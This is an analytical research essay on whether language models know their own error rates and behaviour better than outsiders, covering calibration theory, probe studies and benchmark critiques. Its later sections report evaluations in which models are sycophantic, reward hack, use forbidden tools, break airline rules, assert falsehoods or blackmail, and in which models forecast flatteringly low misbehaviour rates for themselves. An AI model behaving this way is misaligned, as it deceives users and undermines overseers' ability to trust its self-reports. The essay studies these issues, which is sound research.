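Researchers can measure the whole grouping loss without defining subgroups by running each prompt twice. If every prompt had a compliance rate of 0.7, the model would comply both times on 49 percent of them. With the two halves above, it does so on (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 53 percent. The difference, 0.04, is the grouping loss, and about 180 prompts would be enough to detect it in 80 percent of experiments. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends this method to any number of independent outcomes per case. The method suits AI models because researchers can rerun the same prompt, whereas weather forecasters cannot repeat a day. This difference measures how much the forecast could improve if someone inferred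 each prompt's compliance rate perfectly from its text, but it doesn't identify which prompts belong to which half.

### Why a better estimate exposes a flaw

Let Y be 1 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses. For either outcome,

(Y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(Y − p).

The left side is the difference between the actual error and the implied error. The right side is the forecast's ordinary error, Y − p, multiplied by a number that depends only on the forecast. Anyone who can predict the left side can therefore predict in which direction the forecast is wrong, which should not be possible if the forecast is good.

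Gollakota and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let L be the loss predictor's estimate, and let D be the difference between L and p(1 − p). The loss predictor's advantage, A, is how much lower its mean squared error is than that of the implied estimate, when both try to predict the loss. Expanding the squares gives

A = 2E[(1 − 2p)D(Y − p)] − E[D²].

The last term cannot raise the advantage, so E[(1 − 2p)D(Y − p)] is at least A/2. This expression has the same form as a multicalibration check, the test for errors within groups described earlier, with (1 − 2p)D as the test function. So a loss predictor with advantage A gives a test that the forecast fails by at least A/2.

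For the other direction, we start with a rough loss predictor f and let D = f − p(1 − p). Suppose the forecast fails the test (1 − 2p)D by α. We can then build a loss predictor by starting at p(1 − p) and moving a fraction α of the way toward f, or away from f if α is negative. By the same formula, its advantage is 2α² − α²E[D²]. Since D² is at most 1, this is at least α².

Together, the two directions show that the largest violation lies between half the best advantage and the square root of the best advantage, provided that the class of loss predictors includes the mixtures used in the second step. In the example, D is −0.08 for the first half and 0.08 for the second, and 1 − 2p is −0.4. The test function is therefore 0.032 or −0.032, the violation is 0.032 × 0.2 = 0.0064, and the advantage is also 0.0064. The violation falls between the bounds of 0.0032 and 0.08, which are loose in this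 case.

We can also get a better forecast from the loss predictor's estimate by adding D/(1 − 2p) to p. This gives 0.7 + (−0.08)/(−0.4) = 0.9 for the first half and 0.5 for the second half.

The theorem concerns the best loss predictor in a class, which ordinary training may not find. In experiments, Gollakota and colleagues found a robust positive correlation between a forecaster's multicalibration error and the success of loss predictors trained on it, which suggests that ordinary training can find multicalibration failures. But the theorem also implies that finding them is in general as hard as auditing for multicalibration, so a loss predictor's failure to gain an advantage is weak evidence that no advantage exists.

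### The blind spot at 0.5

When a model forecasts a 0.5 probability that it will comply with a prompt, the squared error is 0.25 whether it complies or refuses. Nobody can improve on 0.25 as an estimate of that error, even if the model is certain to comply with half of the prompts and certain to refuse the rest. The factor 1 − 2p is zero when p = 0.5, so the loss does not reveal that the forecast fails to distinguish the two groups.

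For a calibrated forecast p, the loss predictor's best possible advantage in predicting squared error is the average of (1 − 2p)²(r − p)², where r is the best forecast from the loss predictor's information. The average of (r − p)² alone is the added information defined earlier. The factor (1 − 2p)² shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0.5, from 0.64 at p = 0.9 to 0.16 at 0.7 and 0.04 at 0.6. A researcher who reports only this advantage will therefore underestimate how much information an uncertain model leaves out.

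Logarithmic loss has the same blind spot, because a forecast of 0.5 receives the same penalty whichever outcome occurs. Gollakota and colleagues address this by using several losses with different blind spots. In the earlier inspection example, with an inspection cost of 0.2, the developer would inspect at a forecast of 0.5 and either gain 0.8 or lose 0.2, so there is a difference in payoff to predict.

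Another option is to count only whether an answer is right or wrong. The model's implied estimate of this error is one minus its confidence, and a loss predictor can improve on that estimate at any level of confidence. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this version to study models that answer only when they are confident enough. They argue that ranking its answers badly lowers such a model's accuracy by at most √(2A), where A is the best loss predictor's advantage.

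Their proof drops a factor that depends on c, the share of questions the model answers, and the bound fails when c is small. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 50 percent, although 1 percent of its answers are certain to be right and the rest are right slightly less than half the time. A is then about 0.0025, so the bound is about 0.07. But a user who accepts 1 percent of the answers gets about half of them right, while a better ranking would have selected only right answers. A corrected bound is √(2A/c), which is 0.71 here. A small average advantage can matter a lot to someone who acts only on a model's most confident answers.

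### What the loss predictor can see

A loss predictor's advantage means different things depending on what it has access to. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish several levels.

| What the loss predictor sees | What an advantage shows |
|---|---|
| The forecast alone | The forecast is miscalibrated |
| The forecast and the input | The forecast misses a pattern in the input |
| The model's internal representations as well | The forecast misses something the model has computed |
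| Representations from outside the model | The forecast misses something another system has computed or knows |

At the first level, the loss predictor has only the forecast p. If p is calibrated, no predictor at this level can improve on p(1 − p) as an estimate of the loss. At the second level, the loss predictor may be a person or program that reads the prompt.

The third level adds no information in Shannon's sense, because an outsider who has the weights and the prompt can run the model and train the same probe on its activations. But the activations may contain the result of a calculation that an outsider who cannot run the model would find too long to do or too hard to learn from examples.

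Representations from outside the model may come from another model that reads the same prompt, in which case the advantage again comes from computation and training. But they may also contain facts that cannot be worked out from the weights and the prompt, such as whether a researcher has injected a concept.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, had earlier ranked auditors by their access to the forecaster. Auditors at the first level see only cases and outcomes. Those at the second also see the forecasts, those at the third can also request forecasts on new cases, and those at the fourth can also read the forecaster's code. Dwork and colleagues prove that a forecaster can satisfy every auditor of a given size at the first two levels without being much larger than the auditors. At the other two levels, under plausible assumptions, it may have to be enormously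 larger. This is a worst-case result, but it suggests that researchers who can inspect a model's internals should expect to find some flaw in its confidence.

Rabanser and Papernot looked for such flaws in image classifiers. They trained a small network on each classifier's internal features to predict which answers would be wrong, and compared its predictions with the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten categories, the network's advantage hardly changed during training. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, it grew substantially for ordinary classifiers, and it also grew with temperature scaling, which barely changes how a classifier ranks its answers. On StanfordCars, which has 196 types of car, the network's advantage was consistently small only when they averaged five separately trained classifiers.

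Rabanser and Papernot conclude that confidence is close to ideal wherever the loss predictor gains nothing. But they plot only how much its advantage has changed since the first round of training, so a flat line does not rule out an advantage that was there from the start. The loss predictor could also have been too weak to find one.

### Wasted information and private information

If a probe predicts a model's errors better than the model's stated confidence does, the model's activations contain information that the stated confidence leaves out, but outsiders may have that information too. In the running example, the model's self-forecast uses U, its trained inclination to help with a subject, and ignores T, the user's professional reason for asking. T is in the prompt, where anyone can see it. Because the model has read the prompt too, a probe could find T in the activations and predict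 the self-forecast's errors better than the self-forecast itself does.

| Self-forecast uses | Probe finds | Advantage in predicting the error | What the probe adds for an outsider who knows T |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | T | 0.0064 | 0 |
| T | U | 0.0064 | 0.04 |

The advantage is the same in both rows, and only the last column measures privileged information. To fill in that column, a researcher has to compare the probe with a capable outsider as well as with the model's confidence.

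In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions, stated its confidence, and later judged whether its answers were correct. A probe on the activations just after the answer predicted these judgments with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of stated confidence and other observable signals. Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "partial, lossy readout" of what the model represents internally. That conclusion is reasonable, although the probe was trained to predict the later judgments, while the model had stated its confidence in the answers. They did not test whether another model could predict the judgments from the questions and answers.

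Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, go further and infer that models conceal what they know. On math problems, a probe identified Qwen2.5-3B's wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.674 for stated confidence. After only the first step of a solution, the probe scored 0.787, while a classifier that read the text of that step scored 0.590. Yuan and colleagues call this difference a "concealment gap." But the classifier used word frequencies, so it could not check the mathematics, and it read the step without the problem, whereas the probe used activations from a model that had read both. A mathematician who read the problem and the step might have closed much of the gap without any private information from the model.

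The gap can nearly vanish when the outsider is stronger. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) trained a detector on the internal signals of Qwen3.5-9B and, as the outsider, a text model on its questions and answers. On new questions from the training datasets, the detector scored 0.839 and the text model 0.831. On TriviaQA, which neither was trained on, the detector scored 0.874 and the text model 0.765. The internal signals were therefore more reliable on unfamiliar questions than the patterns the text model had learned. But the text model had only 110 million weights and probably encoded few of the answers, so an outsider with more knowledge might have done better.

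## Can a model tell better than outsiders whether its answer will be correct?

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a language model can give useful probabilities of answering a question correctly. They trained a model with 52 billion weights to estimate, before answering, the probability that it knew the answer. On trivia questions, its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.151 and an AUROC of 0.864, compared with an AUROC of 0.5 for guessing. When asked which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the model gave itself an 18 percent chance, which rose to 78 percent when the prompt included a relevant Wikipedia article.

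Such a forecast may only reflect how hard a question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this in a small comparison of two models, A and B, which each had 12 billion weights and the same design but different training data. They trained each model to predict its own successes and, separately, the other's. The table shows the AUROC of these predictions.

| Model making the forecast | Predicting A's successes | Predicting B's successes |
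|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Model B predicted its own successes better than model A did, by 0.026, but A predicted its own successes no better than B did. This may be because B is the better forecaster overall. Averaging the two differences cancels out any general difference in skill and leaves an advantage of about 0.013 for self-prediction. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one pair of models.

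The researchers also looked at 1,476 trivia questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. Each model's average forecast probability of answering correctly was 46 to 48 percent on the questions only it got right, and 41 percent on the questions only the other model got right, so the forecasts reflected more than general difficulty. But an outsider with a record of each model's strong and weak subjects might have been able to make the same distinction.

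### What the question gives away

Correctness, unlike refusal, depends on the world as well as on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that because a model itself decides whether to refuse, its activations must encode that decision somewhere, but the model need not represent whether its answer is true. In the small models studied, a probe on the activations predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise.

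An outsider can learn a lot from the question alone. A model may be strong in science and weak in history, and a random guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Some datasets list only one of several acceptable answers, so correct answers to certain questions can be marked wrong, whoever gives them.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well such clues predict correctness. One classifier predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly, using the question's representation in sBERT. sBERT is a text model with only 22.7 million weights, which can identify a question's subject but stores few facts. Another classifier made the same prediction from Llama's own activations. Seo and colleagues then repeated the test with training and test questions on different subjects. The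 table shows the AUROC for three of their datasets.

| Dataset | Question only | Llama's activations | Question only, new subjects | Llama's activations, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.616 | 0.728 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.619 | 0.686 |

(For Mintaka, the version with new subjects also leaves out questions with only two possible answers.)

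On ParaRel, most of what can be predicted from Llama's activations can also be predicted from the question alone, largely because the question shows whether the subject is one Llama is good at. Seo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated how much models know about their own knowledge. But predictions from Llama's activations still scored 0.06 to 0.15 higher than predictions from the question alone in every comparison. The researchers attribute this difference to the model's self-awareness, but Llama has about 350 times as many weights as sBERT, the outsider in these comparisons, and a larger outsider might have predicted better from the same questions.

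The same caution applies to a positive result in mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's activations from just before it began its answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the model's success rate on competition problems, compared with 0.47 for a predictor that used word frequencies. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probes predicted failures better than difficulty ratings based on students' results did. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models encode a "model-specific" notion of difficulty. Their results show that this difficulty differs from human difficulty, but other models may find the same problems hard, and the study did not compare the probes with another model's predictions. The correlation for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.58 to 0.40 when the model reasoned for longer, as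 one would expect if a model cannot work through a long solution before starting it.

Researchers can hold a question's difficulty constant by comparing two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with models that run the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, the models' activations added little to predictions of correctness across different questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they could still distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The baseline did not include a capable reader of the unfinished reasoning, who might also have been able to tell the two answers apart.

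### Other models as outsiders

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) used other language models as outsiders, training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a set of questions from many academic subjects. When the models were given the answers, Qwen predicted both models' successes better than Llama did. The paper attributes this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since Qwen answers 83.5 percent of the questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3 percent.

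When the models were given only the questions, neither had an advantage in predicting itself. In one comparison, Llama predicted whether its own answers would be correct with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted the same for Llama's answers with 78.2 percent accuracy. Always predicting that Llama would succeed gives about 78 percent accuracy, so these results are little evidence that either model had learned anything.

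Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models, including itself. It predicted its own successes with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on its own record. This shows that other models' records are useful, which makes sense if models tend to fail on the same questions. It does not compare a model with an outsider, because both forecasters started as the same model. The model trained on eight records also predicted the successes of Phi-3-mini, which was not one of the eight, with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

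An outsider who sees the answer can also do well without the model's activations. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a predictor that used activations ranked answers better than the model's own judgments did. Predictors that read only the model's input and output text recovered about half of that advantage.

### Questions on which models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like these can hide privileged information, because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose Gemma's activations show whether Gemma knows an answer. If Gemma and Llama usually know the same answers, a probe on Gemma's activations will predict Llama's successes well without any information about Llama.

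The researchers tested three models of similar size (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on three datasets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). For each question, they recorded a model's activations at the question's last token, at every fifth layer. They trained simple probes on these activations to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and trained other probes to predict the same outcomes from another model's activations. They also used an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers but does not answer questions, as an outsider.

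The researchers first compared the probes on all questions, then only on those where exactly one of the two models was right. They always trained the probes on all kinds of questions. The table shows the AUROC of the probe on the model's own activations minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers.

| Questions | Model predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
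| All | Gemma | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.021 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| All | Llama | 0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| All | Qwen | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.011 |
| Disagreements | Gemma | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 | −0.035 |
| Disagreements | Llama | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 | 0.012 |
| Disagreements | Qwen | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 | −0.060 |

When all questions were included, only Gemma had an advantage in predicting its own correctness, and only on factual questions. Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so Ashuach and colleagues attribute its advantage to better representations in general. Averaging over the nine factual comparisons cancels some of that difference in quality and gives a self-advantage of about 0.003.

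On the disagreements, all nine differences for factual questions were positive and statistically significant, averaging 0.022. There was no consistent advantage in mathematics. Larger probes gave similar results. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of whether they will answer factual questions correctly, but not of whether they will solve mathematics problems correctly.

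The advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15, and grew toward the end of the network. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers reflect whether the model has retrieved the relevant fact from memory. On MATH, the advantage stayed near zero at every layer, and on GSM1K it was mostly negative.

To see whether size mattered, they added the larger Qwen-3-32B. Across all questions, it had no advantage over outsiders in predicting its own correctness on any dataset. On the disagreements, its advantage was 0.000 for Mintaka, 0.022 for TriviaQA and 0.015 for HotpotQA, and slightly negative for both mathematics datasets. Using it as another outsider did not change the smaller models' advantages on the factual datasets, although two of the nine were no longer significant. The advantages were larger at the best layer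 than on average, reaching 0.081 for Gemma on TriviaQA. Qwen-3-32B's only significant advantage at its best layer was 0.045, on HotpotQA.

### Choosing questions by their outcome

Keeping only the disagreements creates a problem, because it selects questions by how they turned out. Suppose two models are each right half the time and agree on 80 percent of questions:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
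|---|---|---|
| First model right | 40% | 10% |
| First model wrong | 10% | 40% |

We want to predict when the first model is right. An outside probe uses only whether the second model is right, and predicts the same for the first. Its AUROC is 0.8 on all questions, but 0 on the questions where exactly one model is right, because its prediction is always wrong there. A self-probe that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 on both sets, so on the second set it appears to have an advantage of 0.5.

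The problem can also arise when the self-probe is more informative than this. For example, its forecast might be a copy of the outside forecast with random errors added. It would then add no information to the outside forecast, and the outside forecast would be sufficient for the self-probe's forecast in DeGroot and Fienberg's sense.

| Share of the outside forecasts copied wrongly | Self-probe's advantage on all questions | Self-probe's advantage on disagreements |
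|---|---|---|
| 50% (a pure guess) | −0.300 | 0.50 |
| 10% | −0.060 | 0.10 |
| 2% | −0.012 | 0.02 |

Adding noise makes the self-probe worse on all questions but better on the disagreements. The last row happens to match the results for Llama on HotpotQA, −0.012 and 0.020, so differences of this size can appear even when a self-forecast contains no information of its own. The match doesn't mean that Llama's probe was a noisy copy of another model's, since the real probes scored around 0.5 on the disagreements, not near 0.

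Ashuach and colleagues recognized part of the problem. They did not train probes on the questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, because the models' results there are exact opposites and a probe could learn to reverse the other model's signal. But they did test probes on those questions. A probe that was trained on all questions, and learned that the two models usually succeed together, must do badly on them.

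*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) examines a similar problem in other fields, where people judge forecasts only by extreme events such as storms or financial crises. When such events are hard to predict, this makes even the best available forecasts look bad. The paper concludes that selecting cases by the outcome is problematic, but selecting them by the forecast is not.

### How much of the advantage could be real?

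Ashuach and colleagues reply to a related objection, that disagreements are harder questions, which might favor self-probes. If difficulty were the cause, they argue, both kinds of probe should get worse by a similar amount, but the outside probes got worse by more. This answers the objection, but selection by outcome would also make the outside probes get worse by more.

The scores of self-probes and outside probes also fell by almost the same amount. The published differences and percentages imply that on factual questions, the best outside probes fell from an AUROC of roughly 0.73 to 0.81 on all questions to between 0.48 and 0.56 on the disagreements. Self-probes scored between 0.50 and 0.57 on the disagreements, so both were close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

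On MATH, the scores of both Llama's own probe and the best outside probe appear to have fallen from about 0.73 to about 0.4. Harder questions could lower a score to 0.5, but a score clearly below 0.5 means the probe ranked the questions backwards. Selecting questions by outcome can cause this, and here it affected Llama's own probe as well.

Still, mathematics provides some evidence that the factual advantage is not purely an artifact. Models agreed on 72 percent of MATH problems, compared with 77 to 83 percent of factual questions. If selecting disagreements always favored the self-probe, it should have done so on MATH too. (GSM1K says little either way. Each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its problems, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04 or more.)

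But the selection hurts an outside probe only as far as that probe tracks the successes of the model it reads. In mathematics, all the probes may rely on features that make a problem hard for every model, and then the selection would favor neither side. On factual questions, another model's activations may show whether that model remembers the answer, and the selection would then put the outside probe at a disadvantage. The layer results fit both explanations. If deeper layers contain more information about what a model remembers, probing them would improve a self-probe's information about the model being predicted, but would give an outside probe more information about the wrong model.

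The artifact suggests that some models have information about their own success. In the example, the outside probe fails on the disagreements because the second model's activations contain information about when the second model is right. If we predict the second model instead, its self-probe scores 1 and a probe on the first model scores 0.5, which is chance, so the apparent advantage is again 0.5. Both models seem to have privileged information, although only the second does. Every model can therefore show a positive difference even if only some of them have such information.

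The embedding model could help here, because it answers no questions and so has no successes of its own to track. If self-probes outperformed it on a fixed set of questions, this artifact would not explain the result. But the paper defines a disagreement as a question that one model answers correctly and the other incorrectly, so it is unclear what counts as a disagreement with an embedding model.

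### Comparing forecasts instead

Researchers can still study disagreements if the disagreements are between forecasts. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models from several companies, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, whether they could solve questions from six benchmarks. When one model said yes and another said no, the researchers checked whether the one that said yes did better.

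Models were hardly better than outsiders at predicting whether their own answers would be correct, and the small advantage disappeared once Moran and Whiting accounted for differences in the models' overall accuracy. The models mostly agreed on which factual questions were harder, and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said they couldn't answer it correctly. In mathematics, a model's confidence seemed more informative at first, but only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could.

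These models could answer only yes or no, which hides smaller differences in confidence. Their activations may also contain information that their stated confidence leaves out. So the result is good evidence against using stated confidence to choose between models, but it doesn't rule out a small advantage for probes.

A better test of the probes would use all the questions and measure how much information a model's own activations add. It could start with the best forecast of Llama's successes from all the other models' activations together, then measure how much adding Llama's own activations improves it. In the example, neither the guess nor the noisy copies would improve the outside forecast.

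Some improvement might come just from adding another model, since its activations may contain information about the question that the others' lack. To control for this, the researcher could add a new model of similar size and quality in place of Llama. If each model's activations improve the forecast of its own successes more than the other model's activations do, the extra improvement comes from information specific to each model. Repeating this with larger outsiders would show how strong an outsider has to be to obtain that information without the model's own activations.

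The outsider could also run the other models and check whether they were right. The researcher would then group questions by these results and test the self-probe within each group. For example, among the questions Gemma got wrong, the researcher would check whether Llama's self-probe gives higher probabilities to those Llama got right. This group includes both agreements and disagreements, and Gemma's result is the same throughout, so it can't count against either forecaster. In the worked example, both probes would score 0.5 within each group, and the false advantage would disappear.

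Ashuach and colleagues already have the activations and results needed for these tests. Three of their datasets contain about 10,000 questions each, which should be enough to detect even a very small contribution.

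## Can a model forecast how it will behave across many situations?

Developers often care more about how often a model does something, such as abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, than about its answer to one prompt. A model can't work out such a rate by simulating a single answer, because the rate depends on many prompts. *Strangers to Themselves* is the most extensive test of whether models know their own rates. In it, Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen ways of predicting these rates for twelve entries from six labs. The entries were six small to medium-sized models and two versions each of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, one with written reasoning and one without.

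### Nine tests of conduct

Blandfort and Pawar divided each of nine evaluations into conditions, which are situations with their own measured rates. For sycophancy, each condition is an academic subject, and its rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons.

| Evaluation | Behavior counted | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees | 23 |
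| Reward hacking | Picks an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points | 23 |
| Capability | Answers correctly | 23 |
| DiscrimEval | Treats demographic groups differently in decisions such as loans | 33 |
| PropensityBench | Uses a forbidden tool under pressure | 10 |
| τ²-bench, policy | Breaks an airline's rules for a persistent customer | 7 |
| τ²-bench, transfer | Hands the customer over to a human | 7 |
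| MASK | Asserts something it does not believe, under pressure | 9 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmails, leaks secrets or lets someone die when its goals are under threat | 24 |

The main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. It is high if the forecaster predicts higher rates for the subjects in which the model gives in more often, even if every forecast is too low. A forecaster who predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

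Measured rates contain chance errors, so even a perfect forecaster's predictions would not reach a correlation of 1 with them. Suppose a model's true rates average 0.3 across subjects, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and researchers estimate each rate from 20 questions. Chance then adds as much variance to the measured rates as the real differences do, and a forecaster who knew every true rate would reach a correlation of only about 0.71. Blandfort and Pawar estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, for each model on each evaluation. They drop any pair with a ceiling below 0.71, since a low correlation there would be weak evidence of poor forecasting.

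They also guarded against choosing prompts that happened to work. They selected settings on one set of conditions, wrote down thirteen expected results, and only then scored the forecasts, a single time, on the remaining conditions. Nine results matched what they expected, one matched partly, and three did not match.

### Taking the model out of the question

Each row of the table gives the forecasters different information. The columns show whose behavior the question is about, or who answers it.

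| Information | The model, about itself | The same model, about AI agents in general | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models, about themselves) |
| The model's measured rates on other conditions | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models, about themselves) |
| Other models' measured rates on the same conditions | not tested | not tested | 0.53 |

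With only a description, models had almost no idea where they would misbehave more. Seeing the exact items helped, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in measured rates, compared with 28 percent for 0.53. (Models saw up to 20 items per condition, one at a time, and Blandfort and Pawar averaged the answers.)

The word "you" did not make the forecasts more accurate, as the question about "capable AI agents in general" shows. The original version of that question also changed some other wording, so Blandfort and Pawar repeated the comparison on the development conditions with the description rewritten in the third person. The forecasts then scored 0.37 when the question was about the model and 0.38 when it was about AI assistants in general.

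This control alone doesn't rule out privileged information, since the same model answers both questions and its own inclinations may influence both answers. Some evidence suggests that this happens. When models predicted how a named rival would do on the Capability questions, their forecasts correlated more strongly with their own results (0.28) than with the rival's (0.21).

Other models' answers are a better test, because they come from real outsiders. Blandfort and Pawar forecast each model's behavior by averaging what the other models had said about themselves after seeing the items. This average scored 0.35, higher than the 0.24 for the model's own answers. But averaging cancels some of the errors in individual forecasts, which favors the outsiders, so it is fairer to compare individual forecasts. A model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with another model's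 behavior, an advantage of only 0.02. On the development conditions, the advantage was concentrated in PropensityBench and Capability, but this pattern did not recur on the test conditions.

Models gained no special advantage from reading records of their own past behavior either. Claude Sonnet 4's higher score may only mean that it is better at reading such records, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read one another's records. The models scored 0.24 with their own record and 0.25 with another model's, so the useful information was in the record.

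The best outsider method averaged the other models' measured rates, without questioning any model. Its score of 0.53 shows how much behavior the models share. But it is not always a practical alternative to asking the model, because a developer who can't build a situation to test one model usually has no measurements of other models in it either. Another alternative is to run the model on similar scenarios that are easier to generate. This was the most expensive method in the study and scored only 0.14 overall, although it was the best method for agentic misalignment, at 0.56.

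### Is there anything beyond what other models do?

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model's forecasts of its own behavior add information to other models' average behavior. They measured the partial correlation between the model's forecasts and its behavior, which is the correlation that remains after accounting for that average. Plain self-report added nothing detectable. With the exact items, the partial correlation was 0.12 (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.20).

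They call a positive result "necessary but not sufficient" for self-knowledge. The outsider here is a single statistic computed without reading the items, so a self-forecast could add to it by reflecting something any reader could see, such as an ambiguity in the question, that affects this model more than most others.

A stricter test is whether the difference between a model's answer about itself and its answer about AI in general predicts how its behavior differs from other models', as it should if the difference reflects self-knowledge. With the exact items, the correlations between these two differences were −0.03 and 0.05 for two wordings, and both intervals included zero. This test could miss self-knowledge that also affects the general answer. Controlling for the other models' forecasts as well as their behavior would avoid that problem, and Blandfort and Pawar have published the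 data needed for this.

Combining the forecasts also helped little. On the development conditions, a weighted average of the self-forecast and other models' behavior scored 0.56, about the same as other models' behavior alone on the same evaluations.

A self-forecast can add only as much as there is to know. Let r be the correlation between a model's rates and the average of other models' rates, and let c be the noise ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of its behavior as

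1 − (r/c)².

If r is 0.45 and c is 0.9, for example, three quarters of the reliable variation is specific to the model. The share was about 0.04 for Capability, because the same subjects are hard for different models, and about 0.10 for reward hacking. It was 0.62 for PropensityBench, 0.69 for transfers to a human, 0.76 for DiscrimEval and about 0.97 for breaking airline rules. These figures depend on which other models are in the comparison. They are also upper limits, since a model may be unable to report some stable habits.

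The airline evaluation should therefore be the best place to find self-knowledge, but it had only seven test conditions. The models were also shown only the opening of a long interaction, so a forecaster could fail because long conversations are hard to predict. DiscrimEval is more informative because it has 33 conditions and short decisions that the model is shown in full. There, the self-forecast had a partial correlation of 0.15 (interval 0.05 to 0.26), but forecasts about the model and forecasts about AI in general had the same plain correlation, 0.26. So if models have some private knowledge of their own biases, asking about "you" does not bring out more of it than asking about AI in general.

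### A favorable bias

Asking a model about itself changes its answers, mostly in its own favor. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they were given the exact items. On Capability, where a high rate is flattering, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

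The wording may lead models to answer different questions. A model asked what "you" would do often states a policy, such as not giving in, and answers 0 percent, whereas a model asked about a typical assistant estimates a frequency. In the wording experiment with descriptions, 72 percent of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent when only the subject of the question changed.

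Explaining the measurement can make this worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average reward-hacking rate of 75 percent when it had only a general description. When the prompt explained that reward hacking meant choosing wrong answers for points, its prediction fell to zero.

| Forecast | Average error, forecast minus measured rate | Average distance from measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| About itself, from a description | −0.19 | 0.25 |
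| About AI in general, from a description | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| About itself, from the exact items | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| About AI in general, from the exact items | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| Other models' measured behavior | −0.01 | 0.18 |

Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI in general, with the exact items, as the best calibrated of the questions they tried. This question does have a smaller average error (middle column), but largely because its overestimates and underestimates cancel. Its forecasts are no closer to the measured rates (last column). On reward hacking, forecasts made from a description were 31 points too high when the question was about AI in general, but only 2 points too low when it was about the model itself.

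### When a model always answers zero

On PropensityBench, every model predicted from the description that it would never use a forbidden tool. These constant answers count as a correlation of zero, so they pull down the average for plain self-report. The prediction was correct in all the test conditions for GPT-5.5 and for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning, and Blandfort and Pawar had to exclude those cases because there was no variation to predict. But models that did use forbidden tools gave the same answer, so a developer can't use it to distinguish them from models that didn't.

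*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found a similar pattern with three other models. The models expressed a strong or absolute commitment to their rules in every run, but broke them under pressure in 2.9 to 6.2 percent of runs. Their stated commitment was nearly accurate about how often they would follow the rules, but it did not help predict in which runs they would break them.

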